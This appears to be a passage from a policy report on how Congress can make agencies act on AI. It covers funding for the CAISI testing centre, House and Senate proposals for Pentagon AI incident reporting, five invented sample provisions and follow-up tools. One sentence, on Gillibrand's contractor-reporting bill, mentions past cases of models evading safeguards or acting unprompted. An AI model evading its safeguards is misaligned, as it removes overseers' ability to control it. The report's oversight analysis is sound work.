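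For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $27 million for CAISI, including $16 million to expand rapid testing of the most advanced models, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. The House Appropriations Committee capped CAISI's funding at $15 million and recommended cutting NIST's total budget by $547 million. It also told NIST to use part of the $15 million for a new grant programme on securing AI chips and verifying their location. If the grants cost $5 million, CAISI would have at most $10 million for its other work, no more than it received in 2026.

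Among the committee's other tasks, NIST "shall" create a framework for securing AI systems throughout their life and must publish guidance on the risks of open-source models, both within 180 days of enactment. Companies may ignore either one. Writing guidance is also much cheaper than testing models, so a centre short of money has a reason to write the documents first. IFP estimates that everything the administration has asked of CAISI would cost $84 million a year, and a minimal version $26 million. IFP wants a bigger budget for the centre, but it based its estimate on staffing at comparable bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

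The same House report gives some evidence of how the Commerce Department treats such instructions. The committee was still waiting for a briefing on semiconductor subsidies that the fiscal 2026 statement had required, and for quarterly briefings from another Commerce agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Commerce promises in its manual to follow report language "with few exceptions" (Section 5). A briefing takes little work, so these delays are a bad sign for more demanding requests.

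In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish CAISI in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year through fiscal 2032. Obernolte called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. If the bill became law, a later commerce secretary could not close the centre by memo, but appropriators would still decide each year how much money it had for testing. In November, Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reported that funding levels remained unsettled, with the stopgap law due to expire on 11 December.

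## Choosing, drafting and following up a provision

House appropriators want NIST to write two more guides within 180 days, although its testing centre is short of money. Firmer wording would get the guides written sooner, but it wouldn't fund any model tests. Anyone choosing a provision should therefore first ask why the agency hasn't already acted.

### What stops the agency

Four obstacles cover most cases, and each calls for a different instrument.

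| Obstacle | What usually helps | Why other instruments fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance: nobody at the agency has looked at the problem | A one-time study, or a regular count | A deadline or funding limit makes officials write an answer before they have one |
| Low priority: officials accept the task but do other things first | A named official, a date and someone who checks | A "should" joins a long list of other wishes |
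| Lack of money or staff | An appropriation for that purpose, with the sum in the act | An unfunded mandate yields a document, because documents are cheap; withholding money makes the shortage worse |
| Opposition from the agency's leaders or the president | A prohibition or a funding limit | Officials can decline a soft directive or answer it with a thin report |

Public records often show which obstacle applies. If an agency agreed to a GAO recommendation years ago and still hasn't carried it out, the recommendation is most likely a low priority. The Pentagon's reporting process, which GAO asked it to fix in 2022, is an example. If the agency asked for funding and didn't get it, the obstacle is probably money. If the president has ordered the opposite, as with the FDA's plans for enrolling diverse patients, a committee that asks for a study can expect at most a study.

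Misjudging the cause of a delay can make it worse. For example, a committee might withhold part of the budget for the Pentagon's Responsible AI office because it believes the staff are stalling. Most of the office's posts were vacant when GAO reviewed it (Section 8), so withholding the money would worsen the staff shortage.

A provision may face several obstacles at once. One example, used in the rest of this section, is getting the Pentagon to report and fix failures of its AI systems. Part of the problem is ignorance, since some Pentagon bodies told GAO they did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems, and an office can't report failures it isn't watching for. The vacant posts also suggest a staff shortage. Leaders who have put speed first may resist any rule that takes a system out of use, though they have less reason to resist counting failures. Recording failures and fixing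 them may therefore need different instruments.

### The proposals on AI failures

The House text is section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 print, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. It would create a department-wide AI incident reporting programme, which Brown, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, calls the first of its kind. Incidents would include events in which a system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits or materially degrades a mission, as well as near misses, where the system could foreseeably have caused significant harm.

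The Secretary of Defense would name an official to collect the reports and sort them by whether they need a response across the department, within one programme or locally. For reports that need a department-wide response, the official would have to require a written plan and confirmation that any fixes are in place before the system can stay in use. Service members, civilian staff and contractors could report in good faith without retaliation, and the defence committees would get a report every year from 2027 to 2031.

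The section sets no start date for the programme and provides no money. It calls for "prompt" reports without defining the term. The first yearly report has no due month, so the only real deadline for starting the programme is the end of 2027.

The most serious gap is in how problems are sorted. Suppose a model on one programme's drones mistakes ambulances for trucks. If the official decides that the problem belongs to that programme alone, nobody has to write a plan or confirm a fix, and the Pentagon has to respond only as the Secretary thinks appropriate. Even for the top group, the official has to confirm only that someone has made the fix, and nobody has to show that it works.

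The Senate committee's version would include a "centralized incident reporting repository" (Breaking Defense, *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones*, 2026). The Arms Control Association describes it as a place to track data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository would help people learn about these problems, but they won't be fixed unless someone has a duty to act on the entries.

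Both proposals concern reporting inside the Pentagon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would extend reporting to suppliers of the most advanced models. They would have 72 hours to report events such as stolen model weights, and seven days to report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour. The Pentagon would have to add this duty to contracts signed 30 days or more after enactment and to older contracts within 90 days. Model behaviour counts only if the supplier had not already disclosed it, so a supplier might not have to report a disclosed fault that keeps recurring in the field.

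Gillibrand's bill also contains a small drafting error. It would require the Pentagon to notify Congress within seven days of receiving a report "under subsection (b)", but subsection (b) covers guidance, and the reports come under subsection (c). A court or a cooperative official would probably work out what the drafters meant, but an official who wanted to delay could cite the error as a reason.

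None of this was law in early December 2026. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate still had only its committee's version. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a Senate vote on taking up the bill failed on 14 July, 50 to 46. Anyone relying on either proposal would need to check whether it is in the final text of 8 December.

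### One aim in five drafts

The five drafts below are invented. Each is meant to make the Pentagon record its AI failures and fix the serious ones, and each is more demanding than the one before.

#### A sense of Congress

> It is the sense of Congress that the Department of Defense should keep a record of failures of its artificial intelligence systems and correct serious failures promptly.

The sentence will probably have no effect that an outsider could detect. It gives no official a task, so the Pentagon has nothing to record. At most, an engineer who already wanted a failure log might cite it in an argument with a supplier, or a member of Congress might quote it when proposing a mandate.

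An evaluator could search Pentagon policies and budget requests over the next two years for references to the clause. If there are none, the clause probably had no effect on the department. It is most useful for getting the subject into the act when there aren't enough votes for something stronger.

#### An instruction in the committee report

> The committee directs the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to establish a common procedure for recording failures of artificial intelligence systems, and to brief the committee on it by 1 October 2027.

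The briefing request in the second half of the sentence matters because, without it, the Pentagon might never log an instruction that adds no money (Section 6).

The Pentagon would probably give the briefing, perhaps late, and describe procedures that the services already have. Committee staff could ask for a copy of the procedure and for five failures recorded under it. If the officials can supply the procedure but no failures, the grade is "body or rule created" at most. Outsiders would probably not see the briefing or the documents.

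This draft suits a Pentagon that is willing to cooperate and lacks only a common form, but it would have little effect on a service that doesn't want its failures compared with another service's.

#### A yearly report

> By 1 March of each year from 2028 through 2032, the Secretary of Defense shall submit to the congressional defense committees an unclassified report stating, for each military department, the number of artificial intelligence systems in use, the number whose users must record failures, the failures recorded, and the date each serious failure was corrected and retested.

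Because this duty is in a statute, the Pentagon would also have to send the report for public posting. It would have to count, which would directly address the lack of information. The first edition would probably be late and incomplete.

The draft calls for the number of systems because a count of failures alone is misleading. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Army reports 40 failures from 100 systems and the Navy reports none from 90. The Navy may have better systems, but it is more likely that nobody there is counting. If the report shows that only five of the Navy's 90 systems have a recording rule, the committee can tell which explanation is right. A rise in reported failures during the first few years would probably be a good sign, because it would suggest that the services were recording more of them.

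A report alone is unlikely to get anything fixed, just as GAO's reports on the Pentagon's late comments did not end the delays. A committee also has to follow up by asking about the dates of correction and retesting.

#### A mandate with a named official and a date

> (1) Not later than 1 September 2027, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, or any successor official, shall open a system for reporting failures of artificial intelligence systems.
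>
> (2) Each program office shall report a serious failure within seven days of discovering it.
>
> (3) A system that has had a serious failure may not return to operational use until an office independent of the program has tested the correction.
>
> (4) If the reporting system is late, the official shall send the congressional defense committees, every 90 days, the current draft and the reasons for the delay.

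This is the first draft likely to produce a working body, and its third paragraph could change practice. An evaluator would look for the official's order to the services, the entries in the reporting system and, above all, the test records of AI systems that went back into use. If 50 failures are reported and no AI system is ever stopped for a test, either every failure was minor or the programme offices are classifying serious ones as minor. To make misclassification harder, the drafter should define "serious" by observable events, such as an injury, a strike on the wrong target or a system acting outside its approved area.

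Deadlines are weaker than their wording suggests. In 1985, the Environmental and Energy Study Institute found that the EPA had met only about 14% of its statutory deadlines. That figure is old and covers one heavily burdened regulator, but agencies did little better with the deadlines in the AI in Government Act (Section 9).

Deadlines can still help in some conditions. NIST nearly met its deadline for the AI risk framework, which it already wanted to produce. Some civilian agencies paused or retired high-impact AI because OMB's rule specified what had to happen to a system that missed the deadline. The third paragraph above likewise sets a consequence for missing the deadline.

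Basumallik and colleagues warn that Congress sometimes sets deadlines that are unrealistically short, and sometimes ones that are too long for a fast-moving technology (section 1533's framework is due a year and a half after enactment). The Pentagon's procedure for assigning a new requirement to an office takes at least three months (Section 6), which is a rough lower limit for a deadline. The House print would give the Pentagon 45 days to brief the committees on a review of its cybersecurity responsibilities and 90 days to send the full report, so both deadlines could pass before the right office has the assignment. The 1 September deadline leaves about eight months from a December signature.

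The fourth paragraph borrows from another part of the House print, on paying for software. That part would give the Pentagon a year to revise its financial rules. Until it finished, the Pentagon would have to send written updates, first within 180 days and then every 90 days, with the latest working draft or a detailed outline. If it missed the deadline, it would have to explain why. Under section 1533, by contrast, briefings follow completed steps, so a missed step triggers no briefing, whereas regular updates would reveal the delay.

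This draft provides no funding, which would have to come from the appropriators. Without that funding, the AI office would have to staff the system with the few people it has.

#### Money held back until the work is done

> Not more than 75 percent of the funds made available for fiscal year 2028 for travel by the Office of the Secretary of Defense may be obligated until the Secretary certifies that the system is open, that each military department has submitted entries to it, and that the Comptroller General has access to those entries.

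The Comptroller General heads GAO. This clause would be added to the mandate, since withholding money achieves nothing without a stated duty. It would probably get the system opened, with at least a few entries from each service. An evaluator could check whether the certificate arrived just before the office would have run out of travel money. If so, the hold probably helped.

The size of the hold determines when it starts to limit spending. If the office spends evenly through a fiscal year that begins on 1 October, the clause's 25% hold won't limit it until the end of June. A 50% hold would do so from the end of March.

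Which money Congress withholds matters as much as how much. Withholding the AI office's own budget would leave the people doing the work short of funds. Withholding money for a drone programme could hurt troops who had no part in the delay, and members from the state that builds the drone would object. Withholding senior officials' travel money affects the people who can order the services to comply. Congress did this in the fiscal 2026 NDAA, holding back a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until the Pentagon supplied unedited video of strikes on suspected drug boats, along with overdue reports.

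The best research on such clauses concerns limitation riders, provisions in spending laws that forbid an agency to use money for a stated purpose. MacDonald (2013), in *Congressional Power over Executive Branch Policy Making*, searched the appropriations laws from 1989 to 2009 for the words "no" and "none", with which riders begin, and identified 105 that stopped agencies from issuing or carrying out regulations. He had found earlier that Congress passes more riders under divided government, so the tool is available to a drafter who has failed to persuade a hostile administration.

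One of his cases shows how a rider can lead to a permanent law. In 1999 the EPA proposed to raise the fees that pesticide makers paid for the agency's work on safety limits for residues on food. Under President Clinton, a Republican Congress barred the agency from spending money on the final rule. Congress repeated the ban every year through the fiscal 2004 law, even after a Republican became president, and then replaced it with a fee schedule it wrote itself.

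A rider lasts only for the fiscal year of the law that contains it, so Congress must repeat it each year to keep it in force. The 105 riders lasted 4.88 years on average, but the median was two, and a few lasted for decades. MacDonald also argues that the threat of a rider can be enough to change an agency's decision, though such cases are hard to count because no rider is enacted.

His evidence covers agencies that Congress told to stop doing something. An agency can obey a ban by doing nothing, but reporting and fixing AI failures requires it to act. Congress can get around this by banning something the agency wants until it has done the work. The final fiscal 2027 text from the U.S. House of Representatives includes a section headed as a prohibition on trainee pilots operating the T-7, a new Air Force training jet, "pending testing and corrective actions". A clause on AI could similarly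 keep a failed system out of use until it passes a retest. This would be stronger than the travel hold, because the condition applies to the dangerous system itself.

Withholding also fails when the agency's own leaders would welcome the cut, as Section 2 noted.

### After the bill passes

A committee can follow up on a provision without another law, most easily by letter. On 3 March 2026, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth about the AI Futures Steering Committee, four weeks before the deadline for creating it. In the letter, published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), he suggested six subjects for the steering committee. They included how well the Pentagon can estimate China's progress, how it would detect secret data centres, and whether AI that does AI research could give one country a lasting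 lead. Banks asked for a staff-level briefing within 60 days, by 2 May.

The timing was good, since the Pentagon could still shape the committee's work around his questions. But he did not ask who would staff the committee or when it would first meet, and four months later nobody outside the Pentagon could answer either question. A letter meant to check compliance should ask for such facts. It's unclear whether he got his briefing.

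In *AI Next Steps Letter*, dated 14 May, Banks (2026) asked the administration for another staff briefing within 60 days, this time on the security implications of Anthropic's Mythos model. In October he and Gillibrand proposed the bill on reporting by large AI contractors. One senator thus moved from requests to a proposed mandate within about seven months, although the bill covers a different subject from the March letter and so doesn't show that the Pentagon had ignored him. Vincent reports that the companies would also have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights, and about past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt. The $100 million threshold would probably cover the largest suppliers, since the four contracts that the Pentagon announced with AI companies in 2025 were worth up to $200 million each. It would miss a small firm that sells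 one targeting model for $20 million.

Basumallik and colleagues think that sustained interest from even one or a few members could keep the steering committee a Pentagon priority, which fits the model in Section 2.

Committees can also follow up a statute with report language. In June the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 CITI En Bloc 1*, a package of amendments, included a direction from Representative Ronny Jackson for a report on the Pentagon's plan for a national security AI institute. The request is soft, but section 224 of the fiscal 2026 act already covers the institute, and if the Pentagon has no plan, it has to say so or draw one up.

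Briefings work best when the law ties them to dates as well as completed steps. For the fourth draft, a committee might ask for a briefing one month after the system is due to open, whether or not it has opened. Staff should request the entries in advance, because officials can describe a procedure well without having used it.

A GAO review written into the law is a more reliable check, since GAO can examine records that a committee would never see. The fiscal 2024 NDAA ordered such a review of the security cooperation workforce, which is why there is a count of 66 provisions. The fourth draft could require GAO to review the reporting system after one year and again after three. The first review would probably show whether the services are entering failures, and the second whether the same failures recur. Congress can then write GAO's recommendations into law, as section 154 of the final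 fiscal 2027 text would do for the F-35 fighter.

Hearings take more of members' time than letters do. The legal scholar Brian Feinstein found in a 2018 study that agency problems raised at oversight hearings were less likely to recur than similar problems that got no hearing. This is about as close as oversight research comes to showing whether an agency behaves differently afterwards, which is what a drafter cares about. The study wasn't an experiment, though, and committees may have chosen problems embarrassing enough that the agency would have fixed them anyway. A public hearing is also poorly suited to an AI failure in a classified programme, because much of the pressure comes from the audience. A committee could hold a closed session on the classified details and an open one on the numbers.

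### What the hard clauses cost

A binding clause must first get through Congress, and a stronger draft attracts more opponents. The clause may be rejected in committee, dropped in negotiations or lost when its bill fails. Attaching it to a must-pass bill reduces this risk. President Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 NDAA in December 2020, but Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021, so the act's mandate for NIST's AI risk framework became law. According to MacDonald, riders on spending bills have similar protection because those bills are hard for a president to veto. But a president who signs the whole bill can still object to the clause in a signing statement, and agencies do not always carry out such provisions (Section 3).

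A provision can also be too rigid. Requiring an independent office to test every correction might be sensible for a drone but absurd for a chatbot that misspells names. If the drafter doesn't limit the requirement to serious failures, programme offices will either overload the testers with trivial corrections or stop calling anything a failure. The problem also grows with time. One rider on eligibility for the Indian Health Service, aimed at a rule published in 1987, was still in the appropriations law in 2009.

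Definitions and job titles also go out of date. Section 238 of the fiscal 2019 act needed the update that Harrigan proposed in June, and the Pentagon has since renamed the office involved. The fourth draft therefore includes the words "or any successor official". Definitions can also conflict. The House incident programme takes its definition of artificial intelligence from a 2020 law, while the fiscal 2026 provisions on assessing models use the one from section 238. A programme office could argue that its software is AI under one section and ordinary automation under the other. Using one definition throughout would prevent that. A clause that expires after a few years would force Congress to revisit the wording.

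Waivers make a provision less rigid, but they can also make it ineffective. A clause on quantum computers in the House print is a reasonable template. It would bar the Pentagon from acquiring a quantum computer until it had validated and verified the machine. The Secretary could waive this case by case, but would have to send the committees a written justification within 15 days, half the time allowed for autonomous weapons waivers. The clause sets no end date for a waiver. For AI failures, a drafter could let the Deputy Secretary put an uncorrected system back into use for 90 days after notifying the committees, and require a new signature and explanation for every extension.
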